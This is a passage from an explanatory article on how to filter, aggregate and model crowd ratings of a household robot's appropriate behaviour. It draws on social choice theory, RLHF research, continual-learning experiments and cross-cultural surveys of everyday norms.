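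But removing people because they disagree can erase real objections. In the earlier invented example, 60% of people give carrying drinks a 4 and 40% give it a 1. A panel of 15 would have nine 4s and six 1s, with a mean of 2.8. If the researchers drop the five scores furthest from the mean, they remove five of the six 1s. The mean rises to 3.7 and the share of objectors falls from 40% to 10%. The remaining raters agree much more, but any filter that removes disagreement will have that effect, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the filter worked.

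Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, trace the problem to assumptions behind common agreement measures, namely that raters are interchangeable and that variation is bad. These assumptions make sense when there is one correct answer, such as whether a picture contains a dog, but much less sense for questions about perception, such as how readable a text is. Appropriateness is surely closer to the second kind of question.

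The majority may also be wrong by the researchers' own standards. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdicts with labels from safety experts. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. Filtering out raters who disagreed with the majority would often have removed those who agreed with the experts.

Aroyo and colleagues instead removed 19 of the 123 raters for how they worked, including people who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This is much safer, because a rater's speed doesn't depend directly on their opinion. The rule about identical labels is riskier when people rate a robot's actions, because someone who gives every action a 1 may not want a robot in the house. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to tell sincere disagreement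 from error.

If robot ratings resemble the kidney choices, removing people who contradict themselves would disproportionately remove those who consider many details and keep those with simple rules, such as "never vacuum when anyone is in the room". That would make the method less fair than it seems, even though it doesn't compare raters with each other. It would be better to repeat a few easy scenes, such as vacuuming in an empty room, and remove only people whose answers to those vary widely. A rater who gives inconsistent answers about vacuuming in a crowded room with a sleeping guest may just find that scene hard to judge.

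## Combining many raters' scores into one

Suppose ten people rate two actions (the scores here and in the examples below are invented). They give vacuuming 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and all ten give carrying drinks a 3. Both means are 3.0. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 2.8 for vacuuming, out of a possible 4, and 0 for carrying drinks. A robot that stored only the means would treat the two actions as equally appropriate, even though half the raters object to vacuuming and none object to carrying drinks.

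Storing the variance along with the mean would help, but it can still miss important differences. The scores 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.2, and so do the scores 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2. One person strongly objects in the first set and nobody does in the second. To preserve this information, researchers have to store the whole distribution of ratings. But a robot has to pick an action, so somebody has to choose a rule for ranking the distributions.

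### Four rules and two winners

A robot has to pass behind five seated guests. It can pass silently (A) or say aloud that it is coming (B). Three guests can see the robot and find its voice slightly annoying, so they give A a 4 and B a 3. The other two are blind and give A a 1 and B a 5.

| Rule | A: pass silently | B: announce it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 2.8 | 3.8 | B |
| Highest median | 4 | 3 | A |
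| Pairwise majority | 3 guests prefer it | 2 guests prefer it | A |
| Smallest share of 1s and 2s | 40% | 0% | B |

The mean takes account of how strongly people feel. Switching from silence to an announcement lowers the ratings of the three sighted guests by one point each and raises those of the two blind guests by four points each, for a total loss of 3 and a total gain of 8. This is a utilitarian way of deciding, because benefits to some people can make up for losses to others. It doesn't protect minorities as such. With nine sighted guests instead of three, silence would have the higher mean, 3.45 to 3.36, though nothing would have changed for the two blind guests.

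A pairwise majority gives a one-point preference the same weight as a four-point one, so a minority loses however strongly it feels. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the problem of intensity, and asked whether a majority that hardly cares should be able to override a minority that cares strongly. The median has a similar weakness here. If the blind guests raised their score for silence from 1 to 4, the median score for silence would still be 4.

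Minimising the share of 1s and 2s gives priority to people who object, however much others would gain. The result depends on which scores researchers count as objections. If they also counted 3s, 60% of the guests would object to the announcement and 40% to silence, so the rule would select silence. The rule also favours actions with middling scores, since it ranks ten 3s above nine 5s and one 2.

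Some outcomes are so bad that no number of good ones makes up for them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention companies that cannot use a text generator at all if it sometimes produces offensive text. Similarly, if a robot served drinks well but occasionally scalded a child, an average over its actions would be a poor guide to whether anyone should own it.

The guests' scores don't include their reasons, so a rule that uses only the scores can't treat identical scores differently when the reasons differ. If the two guests who gave 1s and 5s are blind and can't see the robot coming up behind them, there is a strong case for counting intensity. If they just enjoy hearing the robot talk, many people would side with the other three guests.

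Uneven steps on the scale can change which option has the higher mean when the options are close, but they hardly matter here. Silence would have the higher mean only if the step from 3 to 4 took up more than two thirds of the distance from 1 to 5. Very few people in Kaiser and Lepinteur's life-satisfaction experiments used a scale that unevenly.

Majority voting can favor one action even when another has plainly better scores. Suppose Ana gives tidying a 5 and mopping a 4, Ben gives them 4 and 3, and Cleo gives them 1 and 5. Tidying has scores of 5, 4 and 1, while mopping has 5, 4 and 3, so mopping dominates in the sense explained earlier. Yet tidying wins the vote by two to one. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, call this the domination paradox and illustrate it with a 2012 poll in which French voters graded the presidential candidates. François Hollande's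 grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's, but the same two sets of grades could have come from voters who preferred Sarkozy by about 60% to 26%. That voting pattern is hypothetical, and Hollande narrowly won the actual election. The mean, the median and the objection share can never rank a dominated action above the one that dominates it.

### Arrow's theorem and what scores add

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow examined rules that turn several people's rankings into one group ranking. He wanted such a rule to meet three conditions:

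- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of some third option.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as these scores show:

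| Rater | Drinks | Conversation | Vacuuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Cleo | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.33 | 4.00 | 2.67 |

Two of the three raters prefer drinks to conversation, two prefer conversation to vacuuming, and two prefer vacuuming to drinks. Whichever action the robot chooses, a majority would have preferred another.

The means contain no cycle because numbers can always be put in order. Conversation has the highest mean, but that result depends on a 5 from Ben meaning the same as a 5 from Cleo. Without changing their rankings, Ben could have given conversation a 5, vacuuming a 4 and drinks a 3, and Cleo could have given vacuuming a 5, drinks a 4 and conversation a 1. Drinks would then win with a mean of 4.00. If the scores convey only each person's ranking, there is no way to tell which set of numbers is right, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

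In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) prove that if each rater's scale can stretch separately, no grading method that meets their basic conditions gives consistent results. If all raters share one scale, and any stretching applies to everyone at once, the only methods that work are those that pick a score by its position, such as the lowest, middle or highest. The median therefore requires raters to agree on what a 4 means, and the mean also requires them to agree on how much better a 4 is than a 3.

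Economists have long disagreed about whether different people's scores can have the same meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities was meaningless, while Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks outcomes by social welfare may be justified in using measures that allow such comparisons. Balinski and Laraki avoid the dispute by denying that a grade is a utility. For example, a wine judge can dislike a wine and still grade it highly on its merits.

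This defence suits some appropriateness ratings better than others. Raters who judge a shared norm are somewhat like wine judges. Raters who report how much a robot would bother them are much closer to reporting utilities, and differences in how they use the scale make their scores even harder to compare.

### Majority judgment

Majority judgment, proposed by Balinski and Laraki, gives each option its median grade. With an even number of raters, it takes the lower of the two middle grades. If two options tie, it removes one copy of the median grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ.

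Suppose drinks score 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and conversation scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Both medians are 4. Removing one 4 from each set breaks the tie. Drinks are left with 5, 4, 3 and 2, where the lower middle score is 3. Conversation is left with 4, 4, 4 and 1, where it is 4. Conversation therefore ranks higher, although drinks have the higher mean (3.6 against 3.4) and only conversation received a 1.

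Majority judgment makes it harder for raters to change the result by exaggerating their scores. Someone who has scored an action above its median can't raise the median by giving a higher score, but anyone who gave less than a 5 can raise the mean that way. If the three sighted guests knew that the robot averaged scores, they could give silence a 5 and the announcement a 1, and silence would win by 3.4 to 2.6. Balinski and Laraki analysed a real figure-skating competition in which any one of the nine judges could have produced their preferred order by changing only their own points.

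Paid raters who will never meet the robot have little reason to exaggerate their scores. The risk is greater in a household where people know their scores control the robot they live with.

The median limits the influence of people with eccentric views. Under the mean, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton wrote, they would have power "in proportion to their crankiness." On a 1-to-5 scale this power is modest, since one rater in a panel of 15 can move the mean by at most 4/15, or about a quarter of a point.

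When raters split into two camps, the median can be much less stable than the mean. With the ten raters at the start, the lower of vacuuming's two middle scores was 2, so majority judgment would choose drinks. If an eleventh rater gave vacuuming a 4 and drinks a 3, vacuuming would win because its median would jump from 2 to 4, even though its mean would rise only from 3.00 to 3.09.

Short scales also cause ties. At a French wine competition in 2006, juries of about five people tried the method on 1,247 wines, using a scale of five descriptions from "Mediocre" to "Excellent". A preliminary evaluation found that the method distinguished the wines correctly. But 97% of the grades fell on three of the five levels, and the evaluator wanted a longer scale.

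The most serious objection to using majority judgment for a robot is that it fails an intense minority, such as the two blind guests, in the kind of case where they most need it. Balinski and Laraki call two candidates polarised when the higher a voter grades one, the lower that voter grades the other. They prove that majority judgment then gives the same winner as a simple majority vote, which they count as a merit because polarised voters are the most tempted to exaggerate. The five guests are polarised in this sense, so under majority judgment the robot goes past in silence. An intense minority can win under majority judgment only when the voters are not polarised in this way.

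### Combining reasons instead of verdicts

If researchers ask raters about facts instead of verdicts, combining the answers raises a further problem. Suppose three raters accept that vacuuming is wrong if someone is resting nearby and the noise would disturb that person.

| Rater | Is someone resting? | Would noise disturb them? | Is vacuuming therefore wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
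| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's answers are consistent with one another, but the majority's answers are not. A robot would leave the vacuum off if it applied the rule to the majority's view of the two facts, but would switch it on if it followed the majority's verdict.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, which grew out of a similar puzzle about courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. No procedure always gives consistent group answers if it lets each rater give any consistent set of answers, treats all raters alike, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.

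The dilemma also arises in groups larger than three. If 60% of a large crowd think someone is resting, 60% think the noise would disturb that person, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% will hold both. The crowd will then accept each claim by majority vote but reject the conclusion that depends on both.

Taking means doesn't remove the problem either. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the mean is 0.67 for each of the two conditions and 0.33 for the verdict. Multiplying the means for the conditions gives 0.44, which doesn't match the mean verdict. Means do stay consistent when every rater adds up the same factors with the same weights, for example by taking off one point for noise and one for crowding, but a rule that joins conditions with "and" isn't additive in this way.

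*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority judgments are consistent if the raters can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Ana, Ben and Cleo can't be lined up this way, but raters could be if they all agreed that someone was resting and differed only in how much noise they thought a sleeper could stand.

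A robot can also resolve the disagreement by checking whether someone is resting, since that is a matter of fact. If it finds a guest asleep on the sofa, Cleo was mistaken, and her other answer commits her to agreeing with Ana that vacuuming is wrong. That makes two of the three raters. It makes sense to settle checkable facts with sensors and use people's votes for the remaining questions.

The dilemma does not explain the harsher factual labels in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, because the team applied the rule to each person's answers before combining the results across people.

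### Rules built into the training method

Developers can combine people's judgements without choosing a rule, because the judgements are combined when a model is trained on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people will prefer. The model usually has no information about who made each comparison.

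*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the model. In the robot example, it would include whether a guest is blind. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the company trains on everyone's comparisons together, the chatbot will mention the grants less, which will benefit most users slightly but greatly harm the students who need the money.

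Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method, which uses the Bradley-Terry model, ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every option. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the options that win more often must have higher scores.

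The winner can depend on which other actions are being compared. If the robot can only pass silently or announce itself, silence wins 60% of the comparisons. Suppose the robot can also sound a siren, which all five guests score as a 2. Three guests score silence above the siren, and all five score the announcement above it. The average win rate is now 60% for silence and 70% for the announcement, so adding the siren has changed the winner, which Arrow's third condition rules out.

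The option with the highest Borda count can also differ from both the one with the highest mean and the one the majority prefers. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value option b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest mean, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But b has the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to c.

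Near-duplicates have a similar effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work proving that adding a slightly reworded answer can change the scores of the other answers. It also describes a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The action list in MANNERS-DB includes both vacuuming and mopping, and both warm and cold food. If a team converted its ratings into comparisons, the resulting rankings would depend partly on the decision to list these similar actions separately. An action's mean rating doesn't change when the list grows, as long as raters score each action independently of the others.

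Training a model on ratings combines people's scores by a different rule than training it on comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model that minimises squared error learns the mean for each option, so a team that trains such a model on individual scores ends up with averages even if it never calculates them. Ratings and comparisons produce the same ranking if people's scores vary around the mean in the same way for every action. The choice between them therefore matters most when some actions divide people more than others.

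### Learning the whole distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose dealing with hidden context by having the model learn a distribution of scores for each option. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns the probability of each of ten evenly spaced scores. These distributions can then be used to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between options and not from hidden context. r² is close to the intraclass correlation for a single rater.

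The researchers tested the idea on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half the labels reflected which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful, but the model wasn't told which criterion applied to each label. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompts wouldn't reveal the criterion. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower value for the mixture indicated that the labels depended on information the model didn't have.

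They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The ten-score model did worse (32%) when it ranked answers by their average, but much better (13%) when it ranked them by the 1st percentile, a score near the bottom of each distribution. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. The benefit came from ranking answers cautiously, which the model could do because it had learned the distribution of scores.

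Robot researchers who collect ratings from many people per scene can observe the distribution directly instead of inferring it from comparisons. But the 1st percentile would be a bad choice for them, because with as many random clickers as in the earlier example, it would be 1 for every action. Using the 10th or 20th percentile would filter out most accidental 1s, but would also filter out a real minority of the same size.

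### What comparisons cannot show

Halpern and colleagues survey several newer results that strengthen the case for ratings. If each person makes a single comparison, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild conditions. Many developers also replace people's labels with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

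Theorists use distortion to measure how much benefit can be lost because of this missing information. Distortion is the best available average benefit divided by the average benefit of the option the rule picks, in the worst case. Suppose benefits run from 0 to 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the option that benefits them more. When η is large and each person makes one comparison, the distortion is at least about η/2 for any rule and at least about η for the Borda-like standard method. Distortion rises as choices become more reliable because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much they prefer it. Ratings avoid this loss to the extent that people's scores are comparable.

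Knowing how strongly people feel also allows rules other than the mean. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but multiplying the benefits for one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. This product, called Nash welfare, favours broad approval. It would rank drinks above vacuuming for the ten raters at the start. But with ratings, the result depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 4, a single lowest score would make the product zero.

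A trained model may not preserve the ranking that a well-chosen rule produces. A linear model, which scores answers by adding up weighted features, can rank an answer above one that everybody prefers, because the same few weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies how large a correction to individual options' scores would restore agreement with unanimous and majority preferences. A linear model trained on ratings can make the same mistake for the same reason, even if the mean ratings put the two actions in the right order.

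### Why the mean is still a reasonable default

The mean has advantages over the other rules. It uses every score, so careless clicks and passing moods partly cancel out. If judgements followed a normal curve, a median would need about 57% more raters to be as precise, or roughly 24 people instead of 15. With three raters per scene, as in MannersDB+, the share of raters who object can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse for ranking similar actions. Ozbey and colleagues object to averaging but grant that aggregated ratings make training and benchmarking stable.

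The mean also reflects the intensity of the ratings, which is why the announcement for the blind guests was selected using the mean but not using the median or the majority vote.

The mean is easy to audit. Anyone with the scores can recompute it and see how much each rater contributed. If 80% of a panel is under 40 but only half the population is, an auditor can correct the result by averaging the two age groups' means. This wouldn't work with medians, because an overall median can't be calculated from the groups' medians alone.

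These advantages are a good reason to report the mean, but not to discard the individual scores. A team that keeps the scores can find the scenes where it would choose a different action by the mean than by the objection share, and review them before deciding what the robot should do. The team may need more raters for those scenes, and it should ask the people who gave 1s why they did.

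## How ratings change with the situation, the culture and the period

Suppose raters score how appropriate it is for a robot to vacuum a living room while someone is on the sofa. The mean rating is 4.6 when the person is awake and 1.4 when the person is asleep (invented numbers). If the data record only that someone is on the sofa, a model has to predict the same score for both cases. Its best prediction is the average, which is 3.0 if the cases are equally common and matches neither rating. If the person is awake 80% of the time, the average is 3.96, and vacuuming looks acceptable even though it is inappropriate the other 20% of the time.

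Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because 3.96 is the correct average. The usual measure of accuracy, RMSE, can also hide the problem. As the exception becomes rarer, RMSE falls, but the model's error when the exception occurs grows. The missing feature alone causes an RMSE of 1.6 if the person is asleep half the time, 1.28 if one time in five, and 0.70 if one time in twenty. In the last case the model predicts 4.44, which is about three points too high whenever the person is asleep.

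Ratings can vary because a scene's feature list omits something relevant, such as a person sleeping in the room. This is different from disagreement about a fully described scene, since everyone who sees the sleeper may give vacuuming a 1. Developers can look for omitted features by comparing pictures that have identical feature lists. If raters agree about each picture but the mean ratings differ widely between pictures, the list is missing something visible in them. The check fails when the pictures don't show the omitted feature either.

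A prompt in *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand norms in physical situations, shows how many features of a situation could change what is appropriate. Someone walking a pet dog by a road should keep it on a leash. If the dog is a stray, the person should coax it to a shelter with a treat. If it is a tiny dog facing a muddy field, the person should carry it. A list that recorded only "person with dog" would merge these three cases.

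### When the features are there but the model is still wrong

Recording a feature is not enough if its effect depends on other features. Here are invented mean ratings for a robot starting a conversation. The predictions in brackets come from a simple model that adds one amount for the type of room and another for the number of people.

| | One person | A crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Living room | 3.5 (4.25) | 4.5 (3.75) |
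| Office | 3.5 (2.75) | 1.5 (2.25) |

The living-room crowd is at a party, and the office crowd is in a meeting. The simple model is off by 0.75 on every score, and it predicts the wrong direction for the effect of a crowd at home. A more flexible model could learn all four scores if the data contained enough examples of each combination.

A model could not learn how people feel about a robot chatting in a hospital ward from this table. It would still predict a score for the ward, and that score would look like any other. The only real remedy is to collect ratings in hospitals, or at least to have the robot detect that it is in a new setting.

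### Adding offices to living rooms

*Mind the Context* combines the living-room scenes from MannersDB+ with OfficeDB, a set of 3,000 simulated office scenes split equally among two large offices, a small office, a hallway and a meeting room. The researchers used only the scenes with the robot Pepper, which left 1,000 living-room scenes and 200 from each office setting. Raters scored the same actions as in MannersDB+. Each image had about three sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one score per action, so the results can't show whether people disagree more about robots in offices than about robots at home.

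The model learned the six settings one after another, as a robot might if its owners moved it from one to the next. Neural networks trained this way tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, the researchers kept 60 old examples, about 5% of the training set, and replayed them alongside the new ones.

The model also processed the surroundings and the people separately. Software made two copies of each image. One hid every person, pet and robot behind a rectangle and included ten decoy rectangles so that the pattern wouldn't reveal where people were. The other showed only the people, pets and robots on a blank background. A separate network processed each copy, and a final network combined the results into nine scores. The final network could in principle learn that a crowd affects the scores differently in a living room than in a meeting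 room.

| Method | RMSE | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processing with replay | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 0.86 | −0.16 |
| DUCA | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| DARE++ | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| FedLGR | 2.09 | −0.05 |

FedLGR is an earlier method for learning robot manners, and DUCA and DARE++ are general methods for learning one setting after another. The other three are models that take images and text, and the researchers did not train them on the ratings. They are tiny by 2026 standards, so their results are poor evidence about what larger models can do. Their errors are fairly low although their correlations are weak, probably because a model that gives mostly middling scores is rarely far off.

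The separate processing itself added little. A single network that saw the whole image, also with replay, had an RMSE of 0.79. This differs by 0.01 from the result with separate processing, which is less than the variation between repetitions of the experiment. Without replay, the errors were 0.81 with separate processing and 0.82 with a single network. The clearest benefit of combining the two techniques was that the model forgot less. After it learned new settings, its error on the old ones rose by 0.02 on average with both techniques and by 0.10 with neither. But a single network that trained on all six settings at once had the lowest error, 0.75, so a developer who can keep the old data should probably train that way.

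The researchers had the model learn the settings in five different orders, and the overall error stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. The error for the living room varied more. It was 0.84 when that setting came last, 0.88 or 0.89 when it came first, and 0.93 in two orders that alternated between very different settings. The researchers suggest that starting with simpler settings may have helped, though the model may just retain best what it learned last. Results varied by up to 0.08 between repetitions, so neither explanation has much support.

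All the test scenes came from the six settings in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do in a new setting. The researchers could find out by leaving the meeting room out of training and testing on it. Switching from feature lists to pictures also doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when someone is asleep. The researchers shrank the images to 256 by 144 pixels, and closed eyes would be hard to see at that size.

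### What ninety societies share

The worldwide survey by Eriksson and colleagues covers human behaviour, not robots, but it provides much broader evidence about how well ratings from one place apply in another. Its 150 norms include how appropriate it is to sing on a bus.

Norms varied far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere ranked the 150 scenarios similarly by appropriateness, and they also agreed about what was wrong with the behaviours. The researchers asked some participants whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. When the researchers split the societies into two halves by their moral values, the two halves' answers across the 150 scenarios correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. In both halves, kissing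 in a job interview seemed vulgar and laughing out loud in a library seemed inconsiderate.

Societies differed in how much weight they gave these objections. Eriksson and colleagues measured what they call individualistic morality, which puts care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Sweden scored highest and Ethiopia lowest. Societies with higher scores were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. Running a vacuum cleaner beside a guest is more inconsiderate than vulgar, so Sweden's general permissiveness may not extend to it.

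The samples were not representative, and most participants were students. The large share of students is a limited problem, because a follow-up, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), found that across societies the students' mean ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples. A bigger problem is that the Saudi questionnaire left out kissing, and the Kuwaiti one left out both kissing and flirting, to satisfy local ethics reviewers. These may be places where the norms differ most from the average.

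The differences between societies are smaller than those between situations, but they are real, since only about a fifth of the variance between societies' mean ratings came from having a limited number of raters. Language models are not yet a substitute for asking people. In the 2026 follow-up, Eriksson and colleagues had four models from 2025 and early 2026 estimate every society's ratings. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half and often misjudged which societies were stricter. When the prompt named no society, three of the four gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

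### Twenty years and fifty years

Eriksson and colleagues also compared their results with the 2000–2003 survey from which they took their situations and twelve of their behaviours. The table shows the change for some of these behaviours, averaged over the situations and 22 societies. The scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5.

| Behaviour | Mean change | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
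| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 41% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Most of the changes were small, but they went in much the same direction in different countries. On average, norms became more permissive, as the paper's title states, by about 0.03 points on a scale five points wide. The changes for individual behaviours were larger than this but partly cancelled out. The researchers had expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable, but norms against it became stricter. They suggest that people may now worry more about offending others, even if they disapprove less themselves.

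*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* compares 1974 and 2023 ratings of 14 behaviours, averaged over 15 situations. Most behaviours were rated somewhat less appropriate in 2023, and ratings of fighting and arguing fell the most. Ratings fell further for behaviours that people described as loud, aggressive or taking up space, and these descriptions accounted for most of the differences in how much ratings had changed.

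The 1974 raters were students at one time and place, while the 2023 raters were a broader sample, which could explain some of the change in ratings. The researchers reply that young and old, men and women, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without degrees rated the behaviours very similarly in 2023, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. These correlations support the finding that ratings of arguing fell more than ratings of other behaviours. They are weaker evidence for the general decline, because two groups' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one group rates every behaviour lower.

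### How long a dataset lasts, and for whom

The changes over twenty years are smaller than the noise in many robot datasets. The largest change in the table, 0.56 points for crying, would be about 0.45 points on a 1-to-5 scale. In the earlier examples, where scores for one scene had a standard deviation of 1.2, the mean of three ratings had a standard error of 0.69. A model trained on thousands of scenes averages out much of that noise, but not a change in the norm, which shifts the ratings of all the relevant scenes in the same direction.

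Ratings of which everyday human actions are more appropriate than others probably stay useful for a decade or more. Ratings of robots' actions may become outdated sooner. Wearing headphones became more acceptable almost everywhere as people got used to it, and the same could happen with a robot that carries drinks. This is a guess, since nobody has asked people the same questions about robots twenty years apart.

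Some norms also change within months. Leibo and colleagues point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when changes in the law sometimes led to changes in informal norms about keeping a distance. A robot trained in 2019 on how close to stand to people would have stood too close by the following spring. The two international surveys took place before and after the pandemic, so comparing them would not reveal a norm that changed in 2020 and then changed back. Leibo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a whole group switched to a new convention once a committed minority reached about 25% of the group.

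A dataset from one country probably predicts how people elsewhere rank actions better than it predicts their exact scores. Suppose people in a new country rate everything a robot does 0.4 points lower than the original raters did. The highest-rated action in each scene stays the same, but a robot that acts only when the predicted score is at least 3.5 will do things that people there would score at 3.1.

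Checking for a general shift like this is cheap. A team could ask local people to rate vacuuming in 30 of the original scenes, with 15 raters for each. If the true difference between the two countries varied from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the original data also had 15 raters per scene, the estimated shift would have a standard error of

√(0.5² / 30 + 2 × 1.2² / 450) ≈ 0.12.

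This check takes 450 ratings of one action. Repeating it every few years in the home country would detect a gradual change in norms. Detecting a more specific difference, such as people in the new country objecting only to vacuuming near grandparents, would require more scenes and raters.

### Whether one general standard is the wrong aim

In their 2024 theory, Leibo and colleagues argue that what is appropriate depends on the situation, on people's roles and identities, and on the culture, so developers shouldn't look for a general standard. They say a standard meant for every audience would be a "lowest common denominator" that pleased nobody. They blame this aim for chatbots that talk like customer-service staff whatever the occasion.

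Leibo and colleagues give the example of two phone apps that use the same language model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. The apps have the same capabilities, but a rude joke is fine in the comedy app and out of place in the support app. By choosing an app, the user tells the model which norms apply. They want communities to adapt shared models in the same way, within limits set by developers and governments.

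They also think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, such as courts and habits of compromise, rather than because their members share fundamental values. On this view, a single target for AI would impose some groups' norms on others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and reject the assumption that ideally rational people would eventually agree. They propose designing AI for lasting disagreement, with norms that communities can customise and keep updating.

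The survey of 90 societies very strongly supports the part about situations. It is harder to reconcile with another claim, which Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) count among the basic facts about norms in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They write that norms are "largely arbitrary in content" and that societies often develop opposing standards that work equally well. If that were true of the 150 norms in the survey, people in different societies should not have ranked them so similarly, and the ratings should not have followed people's objections so closely. The more inconsiderate or senseless a behaviour seemed in a particular situation, the less appropriate people found it there, with a correlation of −0.95.

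The two can be partly reconciled, because they are about different norms. Leibo and colleagues' examples of arbitrary norms include which hand to greet people with, what colour to wear to a funeral and whether to take a hat off in a place of worship. The survey asked about none of these. Its behaviours had to make sense in every country, and many disturb other people in obvious ways. Noise from a vacuum cleaner disturbs people much as laughing in a library does. Whether a robot should serve the oldest guest first is more like the arbitrary choice of funeral colours, and a developer would be unwise to assume that ratings of it carry over from one country to another.

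A robot also does not have to choose strictly between one standard and many. A single model can predict different scores for a party and a meeting, or for Sweden and Ethiopia, if its inputs include the setting and the country. A shared model with local corrections avoids the mistake of averaging over sleepers and non-sleepers, and Leibo and colleagues' own proposal starts from a shared model. Because the rankings are so similar, starting from scratch in each community would waste a lot of ratings.

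The argument is stronger for households than for countries. Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms among strangers from what is appropriate among family and friends, which depends on the history of the particular relationship. They borrow the example of a woman staying the night with an old friend, who helps herself to breakfast from the fridge but would not open her friend's diaries. With a less familiar friend, she might have waited to be offered breakfast. Crowd raters have never met the family, so their ratings are a reasonable guide for a robot's first evening in the house but can't reliably show whether this family would let it clear the table while the grandfather is still talking.

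## Training a model to predict the average rating

A robot in a real home will rarely encounter a scene that raters have already scored, so it needs a model that predicts scores for new scenes. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to minimize a loss, which is a formula for how bad a prediction is. The choice of formula determines what the model learns about the ratings.

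Suppose the model has to predict a single number c for the invented carrying-drinks scores of 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1. Squared error, the average of (y − c)² over the ratings y, is smallest when the differences y − c add up to zero, which happens when c is the mean, 3.2. Absolute error is the average of |y − c|. Raising c a little increases the error for every rating below it and reduces the error for every rating above it, so the best c is the median, 4, which has equal numbers of ratings on each side.

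| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (mean) | 3.36 | 1.76 |
| 4 (median) | 4.00 | 1.60 |

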